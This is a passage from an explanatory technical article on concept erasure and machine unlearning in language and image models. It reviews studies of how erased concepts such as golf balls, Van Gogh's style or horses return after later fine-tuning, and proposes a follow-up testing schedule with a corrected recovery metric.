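Because shared wording revived the names, Yoon and colleagues rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the same later training no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the authors it was meant to remember, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

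Aladawi and colleagues add 100 training steps after an erasure, removing any part of the weight update that falls along directions active for chosen reference concepts. For ESD-U, this delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth when the reference concepts looked like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs. Using tennis balls and footballs, which are similar in meaning, delayed it only to the second stage. The procedure made no difference for ESD-X.

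The golf ball concept returned in the paper's own experiment, although the paper claims that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The constraint applies only during the 100 extra steps, and a user who fine-tunes the model later can change any weight. The paper counted the return of Van Gogh's style as prevented because the style's score peaked at 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold. The study covers only these two concepts.

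Aladawi and colleagues describe *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) as a harsher approach, which prepares the model so that related harmless concepts break down when someone tries to retrain it on the erased concept. If the erased concept is "horse", the model could lose "donkey" as well, so the method prevents the concept from returning by adding off-target damage.

Other methods for language models change more carefully selected parts of the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that resistance to relearning depends on which weights an erasure moves, rather than on how far it moves them. Its method builds on the neuron scores that Pochinkov and Schoots used for pruning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets minor components of the model's representations. Adding this to existing methods reduced the accuracy that models regained on all three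 datasets tested, while a rival technique that smooths the training objective helped only sometimes.

Erasure lasts longest in models that never learned the target properly, a protection that removing parts from a finished model does not provide. SGTM models took about as long to relearn biology as models trained without it. Kodama and colleagues similarly trained a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the target. The erased clause returned only when they trained this network on that clause alone, not when they trained it on the other clauses or on all the clauses together.

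Developers may also cause regrowth themselves when they retrain a model to repair off-target damage, so repair training needs the same follow-up as any other training. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this training, which they call "compensation", can repair only part of the damage. After SalUn had erased Van Gogh's style, training on 20 kinds of object left other art styles and everyday scenes damaged.

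### A follow-up schedule

A developer who has removed the components for "horse" could start with three copies of the model: the edited one, the untouched original, and one that has lost random components of similar activity. Each copy then goes through the same later training, with the same pictures in the same order. Several kinds of training are necessary, because each tests a different route back:

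| Later training | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Castles and other distant subjects, with captions unlike the test prompts | Do horses return without related material? |
| The same pictures, with captions worded like the test prompts | Does shared wording bring them back? |
| Donkeys and mules | Do shared features bring them back? |
| A varied collection without horses | What would an ordinary user see? |
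| A few captioned horses | How fast does the model relearn when taught directly? |

The developer also has to decide whether later training may change the zeroed weights. Most users would not freeze these weights, so the main test should leave them trainable.

Testing should start early and continue, for example after 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps of further training, because some concepts returned within 20 steps and others may appear and disappear. Each test should cover horses, donkeys and castles, and include many prompts that don't mention horses. If horses appear in 0.4% of the pictures made from those prompts, a test of 100 prompts would produce no horses about two times in three.

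The untouched copy corrects the recovery fraction for what the training does to any model. Let $E_0$ be the edited model's score just after the erasure, and let $E_t$ and $O_t$ be the scores of the edited and untouched copies after $t$ steps:

$$R_t=\frac{E_t-E_0}{O_t-E_0}.$$

Suppose training on castles raises the horse score from 5 to 50 in the edited copy and lowers it from 95 to 80 in the untouched one. The plain recovery fraction is 45/90, or 50%. Correcting for the untouched copy's decline makes it 45/75, or 60%. The developer should report both the peak and final values, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The copy with random removals shows how much of the recovery is general repair.

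To find out which components have taken over, the developer can ablate each candidate just after the erasure and again at later checkpoints, looking for those whose effect on "horse" has grown. The same measurements on the untouched copy show which changes come from the training alone. As a stricter test, the developer can reset the weights of the suspected components to their values just after the erasure. If the horses disappear again, the changes in those components were necessary for the return. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits erased image models with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. A developer could track such features in the same way.

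What a model draws in place of an erased concept may affect how quickly the concept returns with further training. A developer could test this by training two copies further, one that draws a donkey when asked for a horse and one that draws an empty field, and comparing how quickly each starts drawing horses again.

If the model learns to draw horses again, removing them a second time may do more damage to other concepts. The results from DistilBERT suggest that a concept tends to move to neurons that already held something similar, which for horses could be the neurons that draw donkeys. Before a second removal, the developer should therefore measure again how much those neurons contribute to drawing donkeys.
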